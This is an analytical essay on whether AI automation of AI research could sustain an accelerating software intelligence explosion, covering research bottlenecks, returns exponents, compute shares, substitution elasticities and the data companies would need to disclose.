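In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that sectors with fast productivity growth, such as agriculture and manufacturing, often shrink as a share of the economy, while slow sectors, perhaps including many services, take a larger share. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) combines this effect, known as Baumol's cost disease, with a model of automation. It argues that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is "essential and yet hard to improve". In one of its simulations, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year until they do nearly everything, yet the goods they make level off at about a third of GDP because they have become so cheap.

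Aghion and colleagues then apply the model to research. If research tasks are complements, a one-off increase in the share that machines can do raises the level of research output but not its long-run growth rate, because the tasks left to people limit growth. This assumes that a constant number of researchers can't sustain exponential growth by themselves. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks equals 1, the same increase raises long-run growth. Above 1, growth becomes explosive even without further automation, because researchers are no longer necessary. Aghion and colleagues regard complements as the natural case partly for that reason.

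In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Benjamin Jones calculates how much bottlenecks limit research progress. In his main example, machines take a third of research spending, and the outputs of the tasks combine as a harmonic mean, which corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. If the machines became infinitely productive, their tasks would no longer hold back the result, and progress would be 1.5 times as fast. Moving the money spent on machines to the human tasks would add another factor of 1.5, so progress could be at most 2.25 times as fast. If AI can do only half of the machine tasks, because the others need equipment or materials, the limit is 1.44.

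Widening the range of tasks that AI does speeds up progress much more. On similar assumptions, an infinitely capable AI would speed up progress by a factor of four if it took over a quarter of the human tasks, and by a factor of 225 if it took over 90 percent. Jones estimates that a tenfold speedup would require AI to take over roughly half of the human tasks, however good it is at them.

The choice of a harmonic mean rests on an earlier study that Jones co-wrote, which estimated how inputs combine in hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found that the median field was close to a harmonic mean. That study compared combinations of people, so applying it to machines is a leap. Jones also points out that a computer takes a minute to invert a large matrix from a modern regression, which would take a person a lifetime by hand, yet economics hasn't sped up by nearly as much. Few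 people would dispute this, but it doesn't give a precise estimate of how inputs combine.

Jones's bottleneck lies between the steps of research, such as writing code, running experiments and judging the results, and it lowers automation reach. The bottleneck in the two-part model lies between the parts of the software that research improves, and it lowers pass-through. Both can apply at once. If infinitely good machines made research on one activity 2.25 times as fast, and that activity supplied half of overall progress, overall progress would speed up only about 1.6-fold at first, and by less as pass-through fell.

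The strength of the bottleneck between steps in AI research depends heavily on experimental compute. Jones mentions software design as a field where thinking is nearly all of the work, but AI research also requires experiments, which used most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how easily labour can replace research compute, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Cunningham and colleagues consider the findings inconclusive, and four companies over a decade is not much data to estimate this from.

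### Narrow and broad capabilities

How fast software efficiency grows depends on which ability researchers measure. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from broad ones, which produce economic value. The feedback loop requires only the narrow ones, so algorithms could keep improving faster while AI's usefulness elsewhere grew no faster than before.

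Broad capabilities also accelerate only if the sum of the feedback terms still exceeds 1 after adding one more term. That term is the percentage change in how strongly broad capabilities respond to efficiency when efficiency rises by 1 percent. Suppose the loop through narrow capabilities gives a sum of 1.1, enough for efficiency to accelerate. If each 1 percent of extra efficiency weakens the response of broad capabilities by 0.3 percent, the added term is −0.3, so the total is 0.8 and broad capabilities decelerate. Cunningham and colleagues think the response could weaken if scaling is enough to make AI better than people at optimising algorithms but not at practical work for which good data are scarce.

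Fast-feedback work makes a gap between gains on the test and gains on broader tasks more likely, because an agent improves whatever its test measures. Most of the agents' gains in the speedrun came from adjusting settings, and the maintainer thought these gains were less useful for other models. An exponent estimated from the test would then overstate the returns. For example, if a 1 percent gain on the test were worth 0.6 percent on broader tasks, an exponent of 1.25 on the test would be 0.75 on those tasks. The 0.6 is an invented figure, and the real one would differ between activities. Some speedrun improvements, such as Muon, have carried over to large models.

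Cunningham and colleagues think that in the near term, an acceleration in narrow capabilities is more likely than one in broad capabilities, with rapid progress in software, games and mathematics but slow progress in messier fields. They think narrow acceleration could still lead to broad acceleration. For instance, a narrow system optimizing for a benchmark might discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples while in use, which would help with almost everything.

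### Could a spurt carry AI into the slow work?

The growth-spurt model assumes that the slow part of the work stays fixed, or at least that people keep doing it. But a spurt makes AI models more capable, and they might take over the slow work before the fast part stops mattering, in which case the bottleneck would never limit progress for long.

How plausible this is depends partly on how much the spurt adds to AI's ability. In the two-activity example, the fast part starts with half of the cost, so by itself it can at most double overall efficiency. A doubling is worth about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, by the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues use. That is a modest step, since Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. If the fast part starts with 95 percent of the cost, the limit is a twentyfold gain, worth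 about 19 points, and it is easier to imagine AI learning to do new kinds of research along the way.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, calculates how quickly AI would have to take over new work. In this model, AI progress increases both the share of research tasks that AI can do and its output per unit of computing power on the tasks it already does. Tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.61. If efficiency grows without limit but AI stays confined to half of the tasks, research output can't exceed about six times what the human researchers would produce alone. If AI does 90 percent, the limit is about 370 times. These limits are high, but a lasting acceleration still requires the share of tasks that only humans can do to keep shrinking.

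The human-only share has to shrink at a rate equal to the growth rate of research effort multiplied by one minus the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With effort growing about 2.4-fold a year, the share has to shrink by at least 28 percent a year, or by 58 percent if the tasks were perfect complements.

Tadepalli estimates how fast the human-only share of work is shrinking from METR's time horizons, assuming that AI can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it. The completion times of METR's 96 tasks suggest that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the remaining human work. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and a little under half of that growth came from software. Software's part of that growth shrinks the human-only share by nearly 70 percent a year, which is more than fast enough. Tadepalli expresses the result as a returns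 ratio that has to exceed 1. The ratio is 3.45 for capability, with a 95 percent interval from 0.60 to 8.22, and 1.07 for efficiency, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. The capability ratio falls short of 1 in only about 15 percent of the simulated draws. Both ratios exceed 1 in 49 percent of them, but Tadepalli warns against reading that figure as a probability.

On this calibration the objection looks fairly strong, since AI takes over human work quickly and the efficiency of the automated work is the more likely constraint. But this depends heavily on the assumption about task length. Choosing an architecture is slow mainly because the training run takes months, not because the researcher has months of work to do. METR's tasks are also software and research tasks that a person can finish and someone can score. Tadepalli's model deliberately leaves out shortages of experimental and training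 compute, so it covers the thinking in slow research but not the experiments.

Automating the slow work would also not be enough for a self-sustaining acceleration if its returns are low. As the fast activity's pass-through tends to zero, the condition for such an acceleration reduces to h_1 r_1 > 1, where h_1 is the slow activity's automation reach and r_1 is its returns. If r_1 = 0.5, h_1 would have to exceed 2. A reach of 2 is at the very top of the range implied by current estimates, even if AI labour were the only input, and slow research also needs a lot of computing power. In the example, if effort on the slow activity also grew by 3 a year, the aggregate exponent would tend to 0.5 instead of 0.25. Software would improve three times as fast in the long run, but progress still couldn't sustain its own acceleration.

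Fixed computing power also poses a problem for architecture research, whose past gains grew with the scale of training. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. With T fixed, better algorithms raise capability only until A reaches T. The real relationship is surely less extreme. Companies may also have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they were expanding their training runs and had little reason to look for others. A company, or an AI, that had to improve models on a fixed stock of chips would look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as academic researchers already do to some extent.

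## How could the shift raise the aggregate exponent?

A shift towards fast-feedback work could also raise the returns to research. Some of that work is new, some needs little compute, and published estimates of r leave much of it out. Companies could also move the people freed by the shift to research with slower feedback. Some of these effects would raise r itself, and the others would raise only the effective exponent, which is r adjusted down for inputs that do not grow as software improves, such as experimental compute.

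### Gains that the estimates leave out

Chan and colleagues point out that most estimates of r leave out post-training and scaffolding, so the true value may be higher. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate of 1, which would rise to 1.14 or 2.1, depending on the study, if it included gains across the whole stack.

Even if the past exponent was higher than estimated, a change in the research mix wouldn't necessarily raise it further. Suppose pre-training and post-training each have an exponent of 0.7 and their gains multiply in full, so the aggregate exponent is 1.4 when effort on both grows equally fast. Comparing only pre-training gains with total effort gives an estimate of 0.7. If the company moves effort from pre-training to post-training, that estimate falls below 0.7 during the move, but the aggregate is still 1.4 once effort on both grows equally fast again.

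The size of the correction also depends on how research effort is measured. Ho and Whitfill based one of their estimates on OpenAI's staff and chips, which already include post-training, so only the missing gains need adding. A count of authors in computer vision leaves out the people who post-train language models. An estimate based on that count would need both their gains and their effort added, and the exponent could then move either way.

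Some of the missing gains may have come from chips. OpenAI, for example, scaled up post-training for GPT-5. Published scaling laws help researchers estimate how much of a pre-training gain came from a larger run, but Cunningham and colleagues note that scaling laws for reinforcement learning remain largely unpublished. Gains from giving post-training more chips would stop once a company had no more chips to give.

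Existing estimates for AI research also use training efficiency and leave out the cost of running models, and according to Chan and colleagues, it is unknown whether research on running costs has similar returns. This omission may matter more for the feedback loop than leaving out post-training, because making models cheaper to run directly adds AI researchers. Much of the work on running costs can also be tested quickly, so AI may take it over early.

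### How long do easy gains last?

Reinforcement-learning post-training and agent scaffolding are newer than most pre-training research, and researchers may not yet have found the easy improvements in them. But in the research law, being new does not by itself raise r. Although efficiency grows faster while an activity is new, λ and β stay the same as it matures.

Youth does raise the measured exponent for a while. Cunningham and colleagues derive their formula for r from the way the growth rate of efficiency changes over time:

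d ln g_A / dt = λ g_R − β g_A

Here g_A is the growth rate of efficiency and g_R is the growth rate of effort. If g_A is constant, the left side is zero and g_A/g_R equals λ/β, which is r. If g_A is falling, the left side is negative and g_A/g_R is larger than r.

Suppose r and β are both 1, effort triples every year, and a young activity's efficiency is half the level that effort would support on a steady path. Its efficiency then grows twice as fast as it would on the steady path, so the measured exponent is 2. The exponent drops to 1.33 in less than eight months and to 1.14 in fifteen. An estimate based on the first few months of a new field would therefore be far too high.

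The true exponent might also fall as an activity matures, as Forethought assumes for AI software as a whole. Suppose the exponent, r, starts at 1.5 and falls by 0.1 with every doubling of efficiency. It reaches 1 after five doublings, which takes eighteen months if efficiency grows tenfold a year, or six months if AI triples that pace. In this case the easy gains are a fixed stock, so automation exhausts them sooner.

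The NanoGPT speedrun gives some idea of what happens when researchers can no longer rely on known techniques. The effort contestants needed for a one percent speedup rose sharply at that point but then held steady, so progress continued.

New models may also renew the supply of easy gains, because they need new scaffolding. Whitfill and Wu suggest that algorithms in general probably lose some of their value as companies scale up, since what works for GPT-2 may work badly for GPT-4. These renewed gains make the work look productive, but they don't accumulate. If engineers have to rebuild a scaffold for each of five successive models, and each rebuild is worth one doubling, the software ends up one doubling ahead, not five.

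### Work that needs little computing power

The case for a higher effective exponent is stronger when it rests on compute. Ho and Whitfill combine labour, L, and experimental compute, K, by weighting each with its share of research spending. With c as compute's share, research effort is

R = K^c L^(1−c)

If the stock of chips is fixed and AI does all the research, L grows in proportion to software efficiency A, but K does not grow at all. R then grows only as A^(1−c). Putting this into the research law changes the condition for acceleration from r > 1 to

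(1 − c) r > 1

Ho and Whitfill estimated c, the compute share, from OpenAI's spending in 2024. Salaries of $700 million and research compute of $1 billion give a share of 59 percent. Counting only research staff, including their equity, and using a broader set of research costs gives about 75 percent. They used 67 percent, which cuts r to a third of its value. Even their highest central estimate falls from 1.9 to 0.63.

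That share describes a whole company. If an activity uses less compute, more of its r remains, as the table shows.

| Compute's share of spending | r = 1.0 | r = 1.4 | r = 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-fifth | 0.80 | 1.12 | 1.52 |
| One-third | 0.67 | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| One-half | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Two-thirds | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.63 |

With r = 1.4, the effective exponent is 0.47 for an activity with a compute share of two-thirds and 1.12 for one with a share of one-fifth. Both activities have the same r, but only the second could sustain an acceleration on a fixed stock of chips. In the earlier notation, 1 − c is an activity's automation reach when AI does all of its labour. A shift towards work that needs little compute therefore raises the reach without changing r.

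The whole company might still be below the threshold. If the two activities have pass-throughs of one-half each, their effective exponents average 0.79. The activity that needs little compute would require a pass-through above 0.82 to bring the average to 1. If the gains multiply in full, the exponents sum to 1.59, which puts the company well above the threshold.

The one-fifth compute share is an illustration, and the share may rise once AI does the work. In METR's speedrun test, experiments usually made up at least 70 percent of the agents' costs, even though the contest trains a tiny model. A less wasteful set-up might have lowered that share. When people do the same work, most of the cost is probably their time. At a compute share of 70 percent, an r of 1.4 gives an effective exponent of only 0.42. So even work with quick feedback can depend mostly on compute once labour is cheap.

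### Can AI labour replace experiments?

The elasticity of substitution between labour and experimental compute determines whether compute's share rises as labour gets cheaper. Ho and Whitfill's formula assumes an elasticity of exactly 1, which keeps the shares constant. As AI labour multiplies, compute's share rises towards 100 percent if the elasticity is below 1 and falls towards zero if it is above 1. The table starts from a compute share of two-thirds and shows how much research effort grows if only labour grows.

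| Elasticity of substitution | Effort when labour doubles | Effort when labour grows a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.20 times | 1.5 times |
| 1 | 1.26 times | 10 times |
| 2.6 | 1.30 times | about 170 times |

The elasticity hardly matters when labour doubles, and Ho and Whitfill's correction is then a fair approximation in every row. But the elasticity matters a great deal when labour grows a thousandfold, so data from today's companies provide little direct evidence about what would happen after full automation.

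Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from how companies responded to prices. Over the period they studied, chips became much cheaper relative to staff. If compute per employee rises by more than 1 percent when the relative price of compute falls by 1 percent, the elasticity is above 1. They had only 27 observations, each covering one of four AI companies in one year. Headcounts came from the business database PitchBook and chip prices from rental rates. Wages came from company accounts and from sources such as job postings.

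The first model gave an elasticity of substitution between labour and compute of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so labour could easily replace compute. The second model, which measures compute by the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest training runs, gave −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that more research labour achieves nothing without more large experiments. The results differ because computing got cheaper, but training runs grew so much that the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages.

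In Whitfill and Wu's first model, the estimate falls from above the threshold of 1 to 0.89 when they calculate chip prices differently. They describe the results as qualitatively similar in all their robustness checks, which is true of the second model, where the estimates range from −0.77 to 0.13.

The second model has no direct data on research compute, so Whitfill and Wu set it at one-third of training compute for every company and year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Training compute therefore appears on both sides of the fitted equation, which probably explains much of the very close fit. They concede that the estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed a lot. The one-third ratio is also hard to reconcile with the estimate, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, that 90 percent of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments that year, unless the two sources define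 training differently. I would not rely much on either elasticity.

Still, the two models usefully describe different kinds of research. A kernel test does not get bigger when the company trains a bigger AI model, which fits the first. A test of a new architecture may have to, which fits the second. If so, the elasticity would be high for some activities and low for others, and a shift towards the high-elasticity activities would loosen the compute limit. The company data cannot confirm this, because they do not separate the activities.

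### Cheaper experiments for slow research

Fast-feedback work could also help slow research by reducing the compute its experiments need. A faster kernel shortens every training run that uses it, including the trial runs of architecture researchers. If gains in software efficiency reduced the compute needed for all experiments in the same proportion, the experimental compute that a fixed stock of chips provides would grow with A, as AI labour does. R would then grow in proportion to A, and the condition for acceleration would go back to r > 1. Chan and colleagues list experiments that need less compute among several possible ways around the compute limit. They also suggest better extrapolation from small tests, approaches that rely less on compute, and algorithmic progress that needs no experiments.

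Faster kernels alone cannot raise the aggregate exponent for long, because kernel speed is near its ceiling. With compute's share at two-thirds, a final doubling of kernel speed would raise research effort only once, by a factor of 2^(2/3), or about 1.59. Better training recipes and data have no such ceiling, so they could keep lowering the cost of experiments for longer.

Whitfill and Wu's second model provides a counterargument to the whole argument. Suppose a company's research chips can run ten full-scale tests a year, and software efficiency then doubles. If the company keeps training models as capable as before, each test needs half as much compute, so it can run twenty. If it instead uses the gain to train a better model on the same number of chips, each full-scale test of that model takes as much compute as before, so it can still run only ten. In that case the gain cancels out because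 it applies equally to research runs and the final training run.

The company can avoid this for a time by making its AI models cheaper to run without making them more capable, which would give it more AI researchers but not better ones. It could also rely on small tests. If a test at a thousandth of full scale predicts the full-scale result, the company can run a thousand times as many tests with the same compute. In the model, however, a constant multiplier like this speeds up research without changing the condition for acceleration. To change that condition, extrapolation from small tests would have to keep improving as the software improved.

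It is unclear whether experiments have to grow with the frontier. Based on the limited data available, Chan and colleagues think a software-driven acceleration is probably not possible if experiments have to grow this way, and they call for more data. They cite the scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues and of Hoffmann and colleagues as evidence that researchers can already extrapolate from very small scales. That evidence is mixed, because small models partly misled Kaplan and colleagues.

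### Moving people and chips to the slow work

If AI takes over the fast work, a company can move its staff to the slow work. Suppose 40 of its 100 researchers do fast work and AI replaces all of them. If they move to the slow work and bring a proportionate share of chips, effort on it rises by two-thirds. With an exponent of 0.5, the slow work eventually becomes 29 percent more efficient. But automating the fast work frees few chips if that work needs little compute. If only the people move, and compute's share of effort on the slow work is two-thirds, the eventual gain is 9 percent.

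Either way, the company can make the move only once. If the move takes three years and includes chips, it adds about 19 percent a year to effort on the slow work, which is small compared with the threefold yearly growth that companies have been buying. The aggregate exponent would look somewhat higher during the move and then return to its previous value. The example also assumes that a kernel engineer is as good at architecture research as the people already doing it. Cunningham and colleagues would prefer to treat researchers and engineers as separate inputs, but public data do not distinguish them.

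Reallocation can limit a decline for longer, as in the additive-cost example, but it cannot raise the long-run exponent above that of the slow activity.

A change in the mix can raise the aggregate exponent even if a company spends so well that the last dollar brings the same gain in every activity. Moving a dollar would then leave overall efficiency unchanged, but equal gains from the last dollar do not imply equal exponents. Suppose the two activities with exponents of 0.5 and 1.5 have pass-throughs of one-half and budgets of $25 million and $75 million. An extra $1 million raises the low-return activity's budget by 4 percent and overall efficiency by 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1 percent. It raises the high-return activity's budget by 1.33 percent and overall efficiency by 1.33 × 1.5 × 0.5 = 1 percent, the same gain despite an exponent three times as large.

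AI does much more than shift a dollar of spending between activities. If it made effort on the low-return activity ten times cheaper and budgets stayed the same, overall efficiency would eventually rise 1.8-fold. The same change to the high-return activity would eventually raise it 5.6-fold.

When each activity's share of spending is proportional to its pass-through times its exponent, the sum Σ p_i h_i r_i equals the aggregate exponent times the spending-weighted average automation reach. In the example, fully automating only the high-return activity gives 1.0 × 0.75, and fully automating only the low-return activity gives 1.0 × 0.25. If AI labour responds to better software the same way in every activity, a perfectly run company could tell how close it was to the threshold from the aggregate exponent and the share of its total research budget that goes to AI labour. It would still need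 the separate exponents to predict how that share would change.

### Shorter rounds and higher returns

Quick feedback makes research faster, which is easy to confuse with higher returns. Ord separates the two by distinguishing generation time, the length of one round, from doubling time, which also depends on how much each round achieves. A loop that doubles efficiency in each one-month round has the same doubling time as a loop that quadruples it in each two-month round, but half the generation time.

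Suppose a company shortens its research rounds from six months to one month, and each round achieves as much as before. In the research law, this multiplies θ by six and leaves λ and β unchanged, so r stays the same. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, every doubling takes a sixth of the time. In the earlier table with β = 1, ten doublings took 17 months at r = 1.4 and 91 months at r = 0.8. They would now take about 3 and 15 months. But at r = 0.8, each doubling would take 15 percent longer than the one before, so progress would still slow down.

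Even so, the measured exponent would change for a while. If r and β are 1 and effort grows threefold a year from outside the loop, efficiency at first grows six times as fast as before, so the ratio of its growth rate to that of effort is 6. This ratio falls to about 1.4 after a year and about 1.1 after two. A company that moved quickly into fast-feedback work could produce such a jump even if the returns to research stayed the same.

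Generation time would affect whether progress accelerates only if it kept shrinking as software improved. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation time can approach zero. Improvement loops range from decades, for designing a successor to today's chip-printing machines, to months for pre-training and seconds for scaffolding. He expects the very short loops to run out of gains quickly because they cover only a tiny part of what makes AI better at research. An agent that repeatedly redesigns its own scaffold might improve the scaffold somewhat, but the model inside stays the same.

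If rounds get shorter until they reach a minimum length, and each still raises capability by the same percentage, Ord expects the growth rate to climb while the rounds are shortening, then hold steady at a higher level, and finally fall as AI approaches its limits. The climb would look like a self-sustaining acceleration while it lasted.

Short rounds of testing may also bring a very large automated workforce closer to the progress that the standard law predicts for it. The law puts no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, but Chan and colleagues note that some problems have to be solved in sequence. If an improvement takes ten steps and each depends on the result of the one before, even a million AI researchers need ten rounds to finish it. That takes ten days if each test takes a day, and two and a half years if each takes three months.

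## What data would show that the exponent has moved?

The aggregate exponent is usually estimated by dividing growth in software efficiency by growth in research effort, which works only while both grow steadily. When AI takes over part of the research, effort on that part can jump within months, but the resulting efficiency gains come later. The ratio then changes even if the returns to research stay the same.

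### Why totals are not enough

Suppose two companies each start with an r of 1, with λ and β both 0.6, and with effort and efficiency both tripling every year. The ratio of efficiency growth to effort growth is then 1. At the first company, cheap AI labour makes effort start growing tenfold a year. Efficiency is still only tripling, so the ratio drops immediately to ln 3 / ln 10, or 0.48, then recovers slowly as the extra effort speeds up efficiency growth. At the second company, effort keeps tripling, but ideas become harder to find (β doubles to 1.2), so r falls to 0.5. The table shows the ratio that an outside analyst would measure at each company.

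| Time since the change | Effort speeds up, r stays at 1 | r falls to 0.5, effort grows as before |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| 6 months | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| 9 months | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 1 year | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| 2 years | 0.94 | 0.58 |

After nine months the analyst measures 0.72 at both companies, although returns are unchanged at one and have halved at the other. The ratio is rising at one and falling at the other, but the analyst needs several accurate readings to see that. Ho and Whitfill had only one average efficiency growth rate for each field.

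An analyst who leaves out AI labour makes the opposite mistake. If staff and chips still triple every year and the analyst counts only those, the first company's ratio climbs from 1 to about 1.6 after a year and approaches 2.1. The same event can therefore look like a fall or a rise in r, depending on whether the effort series includes AI.

We also can't work out each activity's own exponent from totals. If two activities each have a pass-through of one-half and effort on them has always grown equally fast, the aggregate exponent is 1 whether their own exponents are 1 and 1, 0.5 and 1.5, or 1.5 and 0.5. All three pairs therefore fit the past totals equally well. If AI then makes effort on the first activity grow three times as fast as on the second, and the budget stays evenly split, the aggregate exponent stays at 1 for the first pair, falls to 0.75 for the second and rises to 1.25 for the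 third.

The exponents become easier to estimate once effort grows at different rates across activities. The aggregation formula then works as a regression of efficiency growth on the growth of effort in each activity. With five activities, the regression needs at least five years or companies with clearly different patterns of effort growth, and it recovers only the product of each activity's pass-through and exponent. Together with each activity's automation reach, these products are enough to judge whether progress is self-sustaining today. A forecast needs the pass-through and exponent separately, because progress elsewhere may make an activity's gains matter more to the whole but won't make them easier to find.

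### What to measure in each activity

| Measurement, by activity | What it would reveal | Sign of a lasting change |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on staff, experiments and AI inference | How fast effort grows, and how much of it AI supplies | None by itself, because uneven growth can move the ratio temporarily |
| Efficiency gains credited to the activity | The activity's own exponent, once effort is known | Gains keep shrinking while effort grows at a constant rate |
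| Pass-through | How much the activity's gains add to overall efficiency | The same gain adds less, or more, to the whole each year |
| AI's share of advances | Automation reach | None for r, but a rising share in high-return work strengthens the feedback loop |

Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish what they spend on experimental compute and on inference for research, by domain and over time. They also want staff numbers that separate researchers from engineers and senior staff from junior. Outsiders have estimated how research compute divides between experiments and final training runs for OpenAI, some Chinese companies and OLMo 3, an openly documented family of models, but the purpose of the experiments remains unclear.

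Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 metrics in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. The most relevant here are how compute is divided among research activities, the number and seniority of researchers, how researchers spend their time, and compute's share of research spending. They consider all of these except the time records, which need tracking software, relatively straightforward to collect. Companies would still have to build systems that classify what their chips are doing. (Alan Chan also led the paper on intelligence explosions cited in earlier sections.)

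Compute's share of spending would be hard to interpret on its own. Chan, Padarath and colleagues treat a rising share as a possible sign of automation, but the share also rises when a company runs bigger experiments. AI labour and experiments both use chips. A useful report would list the two uses separately, because only AI labour grows automatically when software improves.

A company that won't disclose quantities could publish its total research spending and an index of the prices it pays. Growth in effort equals growth in spending minus growth in prices. Cunningham and colleagues point out that no existing price index fits, because the price of computing falls quickly and wages don't, so each company would have to build its own.

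Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest measuring output by how much less compute a model needs each year to reach a fixed score, ideally for both training and running it. They count compute in arithmetic operations, so the metric would miss the gains from kernel work, one of the first activities that AI is automating. Counting chip-hours would capture those gains if the analyst corrected for faster chips.

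Anthropic evidently tracks its efficiency gains. In a video for prospective shareholders, which Willison (2026) transcribed on his blog, co-founder Tom Brown called them "compute multipliers". In his example, a fourfold multiplier lets the company train the same model with a quarter of the computing power. A dated list of the actual multipliers, with the type of work that produced each one, would provide much of the missing output data.

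Brown, who was promoting a share sale, also told investors that the multipliers "stack", each new one adding to the effect of the earlier ones. In the small experiments described earlier, however, gains overlapped a good deal instead of multiplying in full.

Researchers could test the claim by restoring the old version of one component in the latest system and measuring how much more compute the system then needs. Patel and Han's results allow a rough version of this test. With 2025 data, restoring the 2019 recipe multiplies the compute needed by about 1.3, although the newer recipe cut compute 3.7-fold with 2019 data. Restoring the 2019 data multiplies it by about 4, compared with a 12-fold saving from the newer data with the old recipe. Dividing the log of the first factor by the log of the second gives a pass-through of about 0.2 for recipes and 0.6 for data. The earlier calculation, which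 split the overlap in equal proportion, gave about 0.7 for each. The values measured on the latest system matter more for a forecast.

Repeating the test every year would show whether the activities that AI has automated are losing pass-through, as the growth-spurt model predicts. Some of the tests would each require training a model near frontier size, because tests on small models miss gains that grow with scale.

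Cunningham and colleagues list the share of technical advances produced by AI among the biggest unknowns, along with the growth of efficiency inside companies and the division of research spending. The share should weight each advance by its size. If AI found 90 kernel speedups of 0.1 percent each and people found one architecture change worth 20 percent, AI would have produced 90 of the 91 advances, but its speedups would add up to only about 9 percent. Anthropic's index of AI-led work pools all research tasks, so it can't show such differences.

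Statements about a single activity are rare. Brown gave one when he told investors that a Claude model had got Claude running on AMD chips in three days and had ported or written almost all of the kernels. He said that supporting a new type of chip used to take dozens of engineers months. This is evidence of labour saved on kernel work, but it doesn't show how efficient the new kernels are.

### What companies publish now

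Companies publish a good deal about AI's part in research, but little of it is broken down by activity. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Anthropic has reported on productivity, the role of AI in development and the resources used. OpenAI has reported similar measures, along with the speed of experiments, coding agent use broken down by researcher and research task, and how often agents succeed or need help on tasks of different lengths. OpenAI's breakdown by research task comes closest to the data the aggregation formula needs, but it covers how staff use AI, not what the company gains from it.

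In their paper on intelligence explosions, Chan and colleagues say that voluntary reporting is incomplete and uneven, and that current legal requirements either cover internal research poorly or don't specify what companies must report. They want governments to consider standardised reports that include how each company divides research spending among people, experiments and AI labour. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that governments could collect the sensitive figures in confidence and perhaps publish only industry totals. Those totals would help separate the exponents only if they were broken down by activity.

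OpenAI published one of the few figures for the cost of AI labour in September 2026, in a chart that Willison reproduced. The median OpenAI researcher spent almost nothing a day on coding agents in February, about $150 a day in June and about $600 a day by late August. Willison guesses that spending jumped when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Over 250 working days, $600 a day comes to $150,000 a year. If a researcher costs $1 million a year and the company spends another $2 million per researcher on experiments, AI labour takes about 5 percent of research spending. The $1 million and $2 million are invented, but their ratio matches the weights that Ho and Whitfill used.

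Anthropic's prospectus, published in October 2026 for its stock market listing, gives a better view of total compute. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* subtracts the cost of serving paying and free users and estimates that at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and internal use, about five times the amount a year earlier. Anthropic does not disclose how it divides its compute among these purposes. It filed the third amendment to the prospectus on November 17 (*Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026).

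Fivefold growth in compute spending is much faster than the threefold growth in effort that Cunningham and colleagues assume. If compute has a weight of two-thirds and Anthropic's staff tripled, its research effort grew about 4.2-fold in a year. If efficiency only tripled, the measured exponent would be about 0.77. That could mean lower returns, or that most of the results had not arrived yet. The spending figure also includes final training runs, which don't count as research effort, and isn't adjusted for changes in the price of computing.

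According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, the prospectus also reports that Claude wrote 90 percent of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September, and that the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Anthropic had put the increase at eightfold for a typical engineer in the second quarter. Going from eightfold to 45-fold is more than a fivefold rise in one quarter, and research progress is unlikely to have sped up that much. The two figures may measure different things, or the amount of code may have become a poor guide to progress.

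### Experiments that could separate the causes

Companies change their staff, chips and models at the same time, so even detailed records may not show which change produced a gain. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and experimental compute, and Ho and Whitfill had already proposed randomising compute budgets in 2025. If extra compute helped architecture teams much more than kernel teams, and extra labour helped kernel teams much more than architecture teams, a shift towards kernel work would loosen the compute limit. The experiment is expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues propose using AI labour instead of people. That would cost less, but it would measure the returns to agents' work, and agents stopped making gains sooner than people did in METR's speedrun test.

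The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. If a manager answers 20, 50 and 80 percent, the answers imply an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and compute, because 1.2 times 1.5 is 1.8. Labour and compute would be complements if the manager instead expected 100 percent more progress from doubling both, and substitutes if the manager expected only 60 percent more.

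The answers would have to be precise, however, because the elasticity hardly matters when the number of researchers only doubles. Asking about a tenfold increase would better distinguish low from high elasticities, though managers have no experience of one. If compute's weight is two-thirds, effort would rise 1.4-fold with an elasticity of 0.5 and 3.2-fold with an elasticity of 2.6. Asking managers of each activity separately would show whether the answers differ between fast-feedback and slow work.

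Researchers can separate the effects of data and algorithms by training models with every combination of old and new versions, as Patel and Han did for recipes and data at small scale. Ho and Whitfill asked for controlled experiments of this kind because researchers can't hold one factor fixed when they use statistics on published models. Testing all five activities this way takes 32 combinations, or 96 if researchers repeat the experiment at three model sizes. Most of the runs could be small, but only a few companies can afford runs at frontier scale.

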